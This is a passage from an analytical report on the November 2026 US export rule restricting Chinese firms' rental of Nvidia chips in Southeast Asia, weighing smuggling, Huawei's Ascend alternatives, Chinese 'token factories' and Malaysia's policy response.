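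Licensing H200 sales to China would undercut restrictions on renting chips in Southeast Asia. A company that loses 5,000 rented B200s in Johor could replace their computing power with about 11,400 H200s in Shanghai, if BIS licensed them. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling H200s could significantly erode the American advantage in AI. If BIS approved them in large numbers, the rental rule would do little to slow Chinese training. It would mainly move the training from Malaysia to China, where no American operator can switch off the chips.

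### Renting somewhere else

The end-use licence applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so Chinese developers can't avoid it by moving their computing to another country. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may also be affected. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to about 45 times the threshold.

A Chinese company could still rent chips below the threshold from operators with no links to one another. To replace 430,000 H100-equivalents in lots of 758, Chinese developers would need at least 567 such rentals. Small inference jobs could move to these rentals, but large training runs could not.

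The United States is the largest alternative, since the rule apparently doesn't cover chips that never leave the country. The physical supply is also large enough, because King's estimate of 9 million H100-equivalents available for rent worldwide includes American clouds. But American companies want the same chips, and Congress could make a Chinese tenant's contract worthless by passing the Remote Access Security Act. A large American cloud company under scrutiny over Chinese customers may also refuse to rent to them.

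Between the rule's release and early December, companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited by AIAIAI.FYI. At the price Tencent agreed in Japan, that sum would rent about 157,000 B200s, or nearly 360,000 H100-equivalents. Some of this business may not have been for Chinese customers, and companies may go ahead with the delayed deals once they know how BIS treats licence applications.

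### More smuggling

Smugglers might supply some of the missing chips within months. Epoch AI estimates that they supplied 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. They would have to almost double that to replace, within a year, all the chips Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, while paying off middlemen and getting past the new licence requirement in their main transit countries. Buyers would pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

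More smuggled chips may be reaching China than Epoch AI thinks. Nanos and colleagues write in SemiAnalysis that their data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is 1.4 million, near the top of Epoch AI's range. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from OpenAI's newer mix of chips and the gigawatt figure may include some chips from 2026. If it's broadly right, smugglers have already delivered more computing power to China than Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, and the rental controls address the smaller source.

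### Getting more from fewer chips

Chinese developers have had years of practice at saving computing power, and Kyle Chan describes several of their methods. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights for each token, and using a tenth of them takes about a tenth of the operations. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also designed less compute-intensive versions of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Many companies also store and process numbers in fewer bits. The Ascend 950, for example, does twice as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

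A developer that loses a third of its training capacity needs to get 50% more out of each remaining chip to maintain its output. That is a large gain to make at short notice, but it doesn't seem impossible in a field where one good idea can halve the compute a training run needs. However, Chinese developers already use compute-saving methods and would have kept improving them even with the rented chips. Only savings they would not otherwise have found make up for the loss.

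Efficiency gains also narrow the gap with American models less than one might expect, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American ones can apply them to far more chips. Very low numerical precision can also reduce a model's quality. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps whoever is behind, so losing it would hurt Chinese laboratories.

### Which developers lose most

ByteDance has the most computing capacity to lose, with two known clusters in Malaysia that could total about 707,000 H100-equivalents. But it is better placed than most developers to keep some of it. Its largest cluster is operated by Oracle, an American company whose supplies need no destination licence, and any part used only to recommend videos is also exempt from the end-use licence. ByteDance also has the money to buy H200s if BIS allows it.

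Alibaba depends less on the region. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that the company warned the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad, but that a significant part of its cloud division's AI revenue comes from China. Alibaba spent $7.6 billion on capital investment between July and September, 60% more than a year earlier. It can also use its own chips for inference and save its Nvidia chips for training.

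Start-ups such as Moonshot have no chip business and no large stock of older hardware to fall back on. A cluster that would be a negligible share of ByteDance's computing capacity could be most of what Moonshot has for its next model. Start-ups are therefore the most likely to train fewer or smaller models if they lose this capacity.

Huawei would lose little, because it trains its Pangu models on its own Ascend chips. Chinese companies that adapt open models for factories, hospitals or government offices would also lose little, since they need only modest computing power and can mostly get it in China.

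### From lost chips to weaker models

Chinese models are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap depends on the test. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October that the best models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap for Chinese models may grow to as much as nine months.

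Moonshot's release schedule shows how a gap like that could arise. Suppose each new flagship is three months behind at release and then falls another month behind every month. With a release every six months, Moonshot would be six months behind on average. With one every twelve months, it would be nine months behind on average and 15 months behind just before the next release. The gap for China as a whole would be smaller, because other companies release models in between.

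The difference in computing power is much larger than you would expect from any of these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China can use more than 10%, since chips it rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. The United States hosts roughly seven times as much hardware as China, but its best models are only months ahead.

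Each doubling of the computing power used in training improves a model by a fairly modest step, so a developer with half as much is one such step behind. Companies also use most of their chips for work other than their most important training runs, such as experiments and serving customers. A company that loses a third of its chips can protect those runs by cutting experiments or limiting free use of its chatbot. Its next model might then be as good as planned, but the one after that would suffer because the company had tested fewer ideas.

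RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the number of AI "workers" the United States can run at once is a more basic advantage than having the best model. On this view, losing rented chips could set China back considerably even if its models kept their place on benchmarks, because it could run fewer copies of them.

Chips also differ in what they can do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in spring 2026 that China already had enough computing power for frontier AI and could connect more of its weaker chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that total computing power is only a partial measure. Weaker chips do add up, but reaching the same total with them takes more electricity and more connections. RAND expects this to matter more as training moves to clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and estimates that matching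 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Official figures suggest that China's domestic computing power grew by 37% in the first half of 2026. If China lost 15% of its total computing power, it would need about three months at that pace to recover, because the remainder would have to grow by 18%.

| Share of capacity lost | Time to recover at the pace of early 2026 | If growth takes twice as long |
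|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 4 months |
| 15% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 33% | 8 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 13 months | 26 months |

The 15% row is the region's estimated share of all Chinese AI computing, and the 33% row is the middle estimate of its share of training. The last column may well be the more realistic one, because Huawei is using up its foreign memory and smuggling has become harder. On that column's figures, losing all computing capacity in the region would set China back by roughly half a year of growth in computing power overall and a little over a year in training. The delay could be longer for a start-up. The rule would not stop Chinese AI development, but this delay is large compared with a gap of three to seven months.

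Even if the US lifted all the controls, Chinese companies would not have as much computing power as American ones. Kyle Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, or more than $160 billion each on average. In its latest quarter, Alibaba spent at a rate of about $30 billion a year.

### Would denial speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls accept much of this but think it looks at too short a period. A start-up that can rent Blackwells in Johor has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. If it can't rent them, it has to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and each training run exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Better software attracts more users, who find more faults. Epoch AI calls this a possible "flywheel" and points out that Nvidia built much of its lead the same way. Chinese laboratories may also be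 more willing than American ones to share details of their models with a chip maker.

Kyle Chan told Congress that earlier US controls led Beijing to prioritise chip self-sufficiency, and that the controls may speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term even though they slow Chinese AI now. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 domestic companies had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. Hugging Face likewise finds that stronger US controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production.

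The market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because banning the leading product raises the local product's share even if the local product doesn't improve. The growth in production is more relevant, but China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and nobody knows how fast production would have grown without the controls.

Chinese chip output is limited by supply rather than demand. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main bottleneck and finds that Chinese memory makers cannot meet the demand from Chinese chip designers. Kyle Chan puts more weight on the factories that make the processors, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, used to print circuits on silicon. In either case, another order from ByteDance would lengthen Huawei's waiting list without increasing its output. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that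 even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, well above the 1.5 million expected this year, it would produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would do little to change this. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

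I find the reply convincing for hardware until about 2028. Beijing already treats chips as an emergency, and its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, so losing the rented chips can't add much urgency.

The reply is much weaker for software, because improving it needs no extra memory or silicon. If better software let training runs use 40% of an Ascend chip's theoretical speed instead of 30%, every Ascend in China would do a third more work.

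The reply also weakens with time. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM by 2028, but in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei's annual output would be more than ten times the computing power that Chinese companies now rent abroad. Blocking those rentals would then give Washington very little leverage.

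Memory production offers the clearest test. Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would devote 30,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT beats that schedule after Chinese developers lose their rented chips, that would support the critics. If it only keeps to the schedule while Huawei's waiting list grows, supply was the limit. For software, the test would be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Ascend chips, with the chip-hours published so that others can compare it with a run on Nvidia's.

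None of this will show much unless Chinese companies lose access to the chips. Garcia Herrero suggests watching US licence approvals for Chinese tenants, cancelled leases and the price of renting AI chips. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese developers could keep training in Johor, and neither side's prediction would be properly tested.

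## Whether Huawei and Chinese clouds can replace American chips in the region

The November 2026 rule restricts Chinese tenants and also requires any company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia without an American parent to get a licence for its next Nvidia chips. Critics of the controls expect some of these companies to turn to Huawei or a Chinese cloud company instead, which they can do only if Chinese suppliers have enough to sell them.

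### Why American companies fear losing the region

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members make up more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, argued in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule that a buyer facing a quota or a heavy licensing process will look for another supplier, even one whose products are less advanced and less secure. Over time, it said, such customers "design out American technologies". It added that the restrictions also make the United States look like an unreliable supplier, which gives companies that can still get American chips a reason to prepare to lose access. The association cited Alibaba Cloud and Huawei as rivals already expanding abroad.

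Its members want to sell chips, and so does Nvidia, whose co-founder Jensen Huang has also argued against export limits. Egan (2025) makes a similar case in *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that does not sell chips. Egan argues that the country supplying most of the world's computing power will have leverage over the rules for using it. American supply can crowd out Chinese supply, while relying too much on restrictions may alienate partners and encourage a rival supply chain.

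But Egan also wants tougher enforcement against China. She proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and giving other partners enough computing power for everything below that level. This plan would cover a Malaysian bank's fraud-detection servers but not ByteDance's cluster in Johor, so her argument supports treating local buyers well but doesn't justify letting Chinese tenants stay.

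Washington's record supports the complaint about reliability. Within two months of dropping the Diffusion Rule's quotas, it had drafted a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand but did not issue it. It then imposed one in November 2026 with four days' notice. Wen reports that US lawmakers are trying to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. Anyone planning a data centre that will run for ten years can't be sure which rules will apply even two years from now.

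In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), an article in The Straits Times, Zenobia Chan argues that most users in the region care less about having the best technology than about price and whether a foreign government can cut off their access. They also need technology that works in languages such as Thai and Malay, and want to be able to change suppliers later. A somewhat worse Chinese product could do well on those terms.

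The Semiconductor Industry Association also suggested testing the argument by having the government assess whether foreign products "comparable in quality and in sufficient quantities" are available before it restricts American ones. The answer depends on the product, because Chinese companies can install Huawei chips in the region, rent out computing from their own local data centres, or run AI models in China and sell the output abroad.

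### Huawei's attempts to sell chips

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), her prepared remarks promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. The system would also use a DeepSeek model. TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region’s First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei’s Ascend* (2025) called this DeepSeek's first national deployment outside China.

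The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the speech to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule (Fortune, 2025). But Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei. The trade ministry said the project was private, Kannan writes on the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau, and Huawei said it had shipped no Ascend chips to Malaysia.

The episode is weak evidence on whether quotas drive countries to Huawei. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule six days before the speech, although planning for the project had presumably begun when the quotas were still expected to take effect. The project was also small. If the 3,000 units were Huawei's 910C chips, they would equal about 2,400 H100s, an eighth of the largest H100 order that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded.

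Huawei also offered customers in Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia a few thousand each of its older 910B chips, according to a July 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It wasn't ready to export the better 910C, because it had too few and wanted to sell them to Chinese companies that could not get the best American chips. A US official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while Chinese demand exceeded a million.

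| Date of report | Customer | Huawei's offer | Outcome at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend units | Remarks retracted; Huawei said it had shipped none |
| July 2025 | Thailand | A few thousand 910Bs | Unclear |
| July 2025 | United Arab Emirates | A few thousand 910Bs | No interest |
| July 2025 | Saudi Arabia | A few thousand 910Bs | Talks reportedly advanced, but no deal |
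| June 2026 | Latin America | Ascend chips | Huawei was still considering it |
| August 2026 | Egypt | AI data centre for the government | Huawei was bidding; Washington was preparing a rival offer |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910Cs for a national AI project | Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei; nothing signed |

The Latin American entry comes from Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. The Egyptian one is from Сизов (2026), *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story. None of these offers had led to a confirmed sale when journalists wrote about them.

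### Malaysia's second try

Malaysia's September project is the best evidence that Huawei could still win customers in the region. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) programme to give the country more control over its data. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. If it chooses Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly pick Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026).

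It is unclear how many chips Malaysia would buy. If it spent half the budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's newer 950DT, it would get about 12,000. At 0.8 H100-equivalents per 910C, those chips would match roughly 10,000 H100s. That would be a substantial system for a government, but only about 2% of the computing power Chinese companies may be renting in Southeast Asia.

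The November rule can't have caused Malaysia's interest, because in September a Malaysian company could still buy Nvidia chips without a licence. Price is a better explanation. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports "steep discounts" from Huawei during a global memory shortage but doesn't give their size. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei would have to cut the price of the 950DT by about 70% to match Nvidia's B300 on computing power per dollar. For inference that depends mainly on memory speed, a small discount could be enough.

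Huawei can sell every chip at home, so steep discounts abroad would be odd. If the discounts are real, Huawei or the Chinese government is probably paying for a foothold in a foreign market.

Huawei also has more 910Cs to offer than it did in 2025. It planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, though Epoch AI expects fewer. But Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory for the 910C is running out, so Telekom Malaysia could end up with a chip that Huawei can no longer make in quantity. It might then have to expand with the 950 line, which Stan describes as still in limited production.

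### The American warning about Ascend chips

Buyers of Huawei chips also take a legal risk. BIS published its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* on 13 May 2025, the same day the Commerce Department told it not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The guidance warns companies in the United States and abroad that using advanced Chinese AI chips may violate US export rules, even if the buyer and seller are both foreign.

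US export rules cover foreign-made chips if their designers used certain American software or if the factory's equipment derives from American technology. BIS thinks all advanced Chinese AI chips are likely to meet one of these conditions. If so, Huawei would have needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. Without those licences, the transfers probably broke US rules. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone from knowingly buying, using, financing or servicing chips involved in such a violation, and after a public warning a buyer would struggle to claim ignorance.

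The BIS guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but the list isn't exhaustive. An Ascend 950 with half the computing power of an H100 has a TPP of about 7,900, well above the main threshold of 4,800, so buyers probably couldn't avoid the restrictions by choosing the newer chip. They are supposed to check with their supplier that the necessary licences exist. The penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges, and BIS makes an exception only for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or test it.

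BIS originally warned about using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world", according to Advisor Perspectives, but removed the phrase after Beijing objected. The removal changed little, since the guidance still applies to companies abroad.

No government has yet tested the warning by openly ignoring it. An American court seems very unlikely to jail Telekom Malaysia's managers, but BIS could plausibly cut the company off from American technology. The November rule strengthens this threat because Telekom Malaysia now needs a licence for Nvidia chips from BIS, the same agency whose warning it would have ignored. The rule therefore gives local buyers a reason to consider Huawei but also makes choosing Huawei riskier.

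### Moving software from Nvidia to Huawei

Most AI developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch and rarely program the chip directly. The framework runs each mathematical operation using a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip. Nvidia's kernels belong to CUDA, the software platform it has been building for almost twenty years. Huawei has its own platform, CANN.

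To move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, engineers switch the framework to Huawei's software and find the operations it lacks or runs slowly. They rewrite any kernels they wrote for Nvidia's chips, then check that the model still gives correct answers and runs fast enough. Data centre staff also have to learn new tools for finding faults and connecting chips.

Running a popular open model on Huawei's chips is fairly easy, because Huawei or the model's developer has often done most of the work of adapting it. Training is much harder, since a fault can spoil weeks of work on thousands of chips. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Malaysian telecoms company with less experience is unlikely to find it easy.

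The total cost of moving to Huawei chips depends little on how many a company buys. If the move takes ten engineers half a year, at $100,000 a year each, it costs $500,000. That is $5,000 per chip for a company with 100 chips, a quarter of the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, and $50 per chip for a company with 10,000. Small companies therefore have the least reason to buy Huawei hardware, while a national project can afford the move.

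The same cost would apply to returning to Nvidia later, which is why supporters of American exports worry even about a few thousand chips. If Malaysia trains its public-sector engineers on Huawei's CANN software and builds its government systems around it, a slightly better Nvidia chip would not be enough to make the country switch back.

### Chinese clouds with local data centres

Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run cloud data centres in Southeast Asia. A local company can rent computing power or a finished AI model from them and leave the hardware and most of the software work to the provider. For most shops, banks and software developers, renting is more realistic than buying Huawei's Ascend chips because they can start with a few dollars' worth.

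Much of what these clouds sell, such as storage and web hosting, needs no advanced chips and is barely affected by the rule, but their AI services do need them. Garcia Herrero describes the region's data centres as a source of computing power that Chinese firms can lease to users around the world, and that power comes from the latest American chips. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed, for example, were for Nvidia hardware. None of the three publishes how many AI chips it uses for Southeast Asian customers, so it is impossible to tell how much they could offer a company that wants to leave an American supplier.

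A Malaysian company that turned to a Chinese cloud because it could not get Nvidia chips might end up using Nvidia chips anyway. The Chinese cloud would also have more trouble getting new ones, because BIS would probably refuse to let it buy them and it now needs an end-use licence to rent them in large numbers, apparently even if the final customers are Malaysian. Its American competitors face neither obstacle when they buy chips to serve the same customers. The rule therefore hurts Chinese companies in this part of the market, although they are supposed to benefit from it.

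Chinese clouds could install Chinese chips instead, but these are scarce, and the rule is increasing demand for them in China. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) cites four people who say the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. Alibaba would gain nothing for training by sending a chip to Johor instead of using it in Hangzhou. If it used the chip to run a chatbot for Malaysian users, it might gain slightly faster replies and a way to keep their data in the country.

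### AI answers from Nanning

The third option avoids exporting chips. *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026), an article on the state-run site China Economic Net, describes a business that runs AI models in China and charges foreign customers by the token. A short reply to a shopper uses a few hundred tokens, and a summary of a contract uses a few thousand.

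Runjian, a company from the Guangxi region, launched such a "token factory" on 18 July 2026. Its site is in the regional capital, Nanning, a few hundred kilometres from Hanoi, and has a dedicated data line to Southeast Asia. Guangxi also has plenty of hydropower, which helps in a business where electricity can make up 40 to 60 percent of operating costs. Runjian signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners, including Malaysia's National Aerospace and Defence Industries. The launch shows that Runjian wants to export AI services, but 富 gives no token prices or sales volumes that would show whether it has many customers.

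A few chips can serve many companies. A company that answers 10,000 customers a day with 300 tokens each needs 3 million tokens a day, or about 35 per second on average. A modern AI server can produce thousands per second when it handles many requests together, so one server in Nanning could serve dozens of such companies. None of them would have to buy a chip, get a licence or move software to Huawei's platform.

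In 2025, Huawei offered foreign customers 910B chips and remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that uses the 910C chips Huawei would not export. Chinese companies do the reverse when they remotely use data centres in Johor.

The main obstacle is that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep records in their own country, and more governments are introducing such rules. Runjian says it can install systems on a customer's premises, but it would then have to export hardware after all. It is also working on encryption that would let a provider process a request without being able to read it. The Malaysian project that interests Huawei is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country, so a token factory in Nanning could hardly replace it.

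The legal position is less clear for remote use of Ascend chips than for chips in a local data centre. The BIS guidance on Ascend chips does not mention remote use, and somebody who buys tokens may not know which chips produced them.

Customers can also switch token suppliers much more easily than chip suppliers. Many token suppliers use nearly identical interfaces, so a company can often switch by changing a few lines of code. Although tokens are the easiest Chinese product to sell in large quantities, they therefore give China the least lasting hold over its customers. Huawei chips would give China a more lasting hold, but Huawei has few to spare.

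Chinese models can spread without Chinese chips. A company in Jakarta can download an open model from DeepSeek or Moonshot and run it on Nvidia hardware. Chan lists censorship, data governance and political influence as concerns about Chinese AI platforms, and some of these apply to the models wherever they run. Tightening or loosening American chip controls would do little about that.

### Who is refused American chips

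The predictions of a backfire are about buyers that can't get American chips, but the rule treats different buyers very differently.

| Buyer in Southeast Asia | Access to American chips | Most likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-headquartered firm | Presumption of denial for purchases; licence for large rentals | Chips in China |
| American cloud company | No destination licence, if its supplier files reports | None needed |
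| Local bank or hospital | Can rent from an American cloud | Chinese cloud or tokens, if cheaper |
| Local data-centre operator | Destination licence for new chips | Waiting |
| Government that wants its own hardware | Destination licence for new chips | Waiting, or Huawei |

Chinese firms are the most likely to be refused American chips. Nvidia loses sales when they switch to Chinese chips, and the American companies are right to complain about that. But most of this business goes to data centres in China and does not make Malaysia or Thailand more dependent on Huawei.

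Local companies face delay and paperwork, and small ones are worse off in one respect than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, that rule's exception for small orders let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A Malaysian operator that wants 100 B200s for a local bank now needs a licence, even though the order is far below that limit. But the new rule has no national quotas, and the bank can rent from an American cloud instead.

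Governments are the most likely to choose Huawei, because renting servers from an American company doesn't give them what they want from a national AI project. They can also pay for the software work and may care more about independence than cost per chip. These projects are a small part of the region's computing, but they are prominent, and other public bodies may copy them.

In 2023, the United States extended its licence requirement for chip exports to Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. By 2025, the two Gulf countries had agreed deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, and parties in the Emirates had shown no interest in Huawei's offer. In Vietnam, US restrictions have lengthened the wait for high-end AI chips from eight weeks to 26, according to an Asia Times report that 富 cites. The Vietnamese company FPT still built its AI facility with chips subject to US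 controls.

These cases suggest that buyers will wait a long time for American chips, at least when Huawei has no good alternative. Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips at the time. The Gulf deals also had President Trump's personal backing, which a data-centre operator in Johor can't count on.

### A shortage now, but perhaps not in 2030

For the next year or two, Huawei will make too few chips to replace American ones in the region on a large scale, and Chinese companies want nearly all of what it makes. The November rule makes the shortage worse for foreign customers. The more Nvidia chips ByteDance and Alibaba lose in Malaysia, the more Ascends they will want at home, which will leave Huawei with fewer to export.

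But gaining a foothold would take far fewer chips than replacing Nvidia. The Diffusion Rule's quotas give a rough idea of how many. Each country outside the closest allies could import 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, from 2025 to 2027. For all four Southeast Asian countries, the total is 200,000 over three years, or 67,000 a year. Huawei could supply that yearly amount with less than 8% of its 2026 output. It would have to sell fewer chips to Chinese customers, which it might do if Beijing asked.

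US officials disagreed in 2025 about how to respond to Huawei's small offers. Some saw them as a reason to approve American exports quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and send them larger shipments. Others thought they showed that Washington could take its time and use Nvidia's dominance to demand better security from foreign data centres. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress not to take too much comfort from China's low production, "because we know they have global ambitions".

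The officials who wanted to take their time have been right so far. More than a year later, Huawei was still offering thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands, and Malaysia had not signed anything. But the officials' argument gets weaker as Chinese production grows.

Demand in Southeast Asia is growing too. Indonesia wants more than 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2029, up from 274 late last year. The country's data centre association says roughly 30% of present capacity is suitable for AI. If that share held, Indonesia would have room for about 570,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, or nearly two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. If Huawei makes only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese memory by 2028, as Epoch AI expects, it could not fill that space by 2029 without neglecting China. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could fill it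 with less than 5% of a year's output.

Buyers can tolerate a 26-week wait for an Nvidia chip when the alternative is a few thousand old Ascends, but the wait would be much harder to defend if Huawei could supply them next month. Washington therefore has perhaps three or four years in which slow licensing will annoy local companies without losing many of them. The number that build on American chips in that time depends largely on how quickly BIS approves orders from buyers with no Chinese tenants.

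## How the region's governments and investors have responded

Huawei's shortage of chips limits how far Southeast Asia can turn to China, and any such turn also depends on whether governments there want it. Critics of the November 2026 rule expect American pressure to push countries such as Malaysia towards Beijing. By early December, Malaysia was cooperating with Washington against smuggling while promising to keep working with Chinese companies. Singapore was also cooperating, and Thai officials were playing down the problem. Banks reacted faster than all three governments.

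### What hedging predicts

Political scientists call it hedging when a state keeps close ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. Hosting a data centre in Johor with American chips and a Chinese tenant is an example. Wen describes the region's professed neutrality, its eagerness to do business with both Washington and Beijing, as part of its appeal to technology companies.

Hedging works as long as neither power forces a choice. When one does, a hedging state can comply, delay, bargain for better terms or turn to the other power. All four responses are compatible with hedging, so the idea can explain almost any response after the fact.

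A government that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing can be expected to comply with one power's demands when this does little harm to its relations with the other, and to resist when it would have to shut the other out. Malaysia can stop smugglers without much damage to its relations with Beijing, which can hardly object in public to Malaysia enforcing its own customs law. It is more likely to resist evicting ByteDance, because that would mean shutting out a Chinese company.

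If the backfire argument is right, governments will cooperate less with Washington after the rule and start buying Chinese chips.

### Malaysia

Malaysia began cooperating well before the rule. In July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, it started requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country, though the permits did not restrict chip rental. The US had already drafted a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand, so Malaysia had good reason to show that it could police the trade itself.

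In October 2025 Malaysia also signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, in which it promised to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The clause was part of a tariff negotiation, so it is better evidence of what Malaysia would give for access to the American market than of support for the controls. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres still had no legal duty to disclose their end users when the November rule came out, though the government was considering a monitoring law.

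The government's position shifted in November. On the 10th, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, with new American controls widely expected, his ministry said it had not cleared the company, Teoh reports.

BIS announced its rule on 16 November. Two days later, Johari said that operators who want American chips must comply with American regulations, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The rule's text was already public, so waiting for official notice gave Malaysia a little more time.

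Malaysia was much quicker to act against named companies. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the trade ministry had the country's investment authority tell data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The instruction goes further than the US blacklist, which does not in itself ban renting floor space to listed companies.

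The notice also affects Alibaba, a large Chinese company, because its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, is one of the seven. But it doesn't cover ByteDance, Tencent or the rest of Alibaba. It is unclear what would happen to an operator that ignored the notice, since the ministry threatened action only against parties that break the law.

On 1 December Johari asked the United States for the names of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the new controls without proper records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia is partly responsible for this problem, because it requires no licence to import the chips. But the request is reasonable, because BIS will now receive licence applications for many of these shipments, and reports on shipments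 to American-owned buyers, so it will soon know much more about them than Malaysia does.

The request also moves some of the work to Washington. On the same day, Ariffin (2026) reported in *US chip curbs* that Malaysia wanted further clarification before implementing the controls. That could be ordinary caution about a complicated foreign rule or a way of delaying, and a few weeks of correspondence would not show which.

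In another statement, on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition on chips that American companies produce in Malaysia for the US market, according to The Star's *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from making chips in Malaysia for their own countries. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the condition for American companies but refused limits on other investors, which could be mistaken for a position on the data-centre rule. He was not promising ByteDance a supply of Nvidia chips, which Malaysia could not do anyway.

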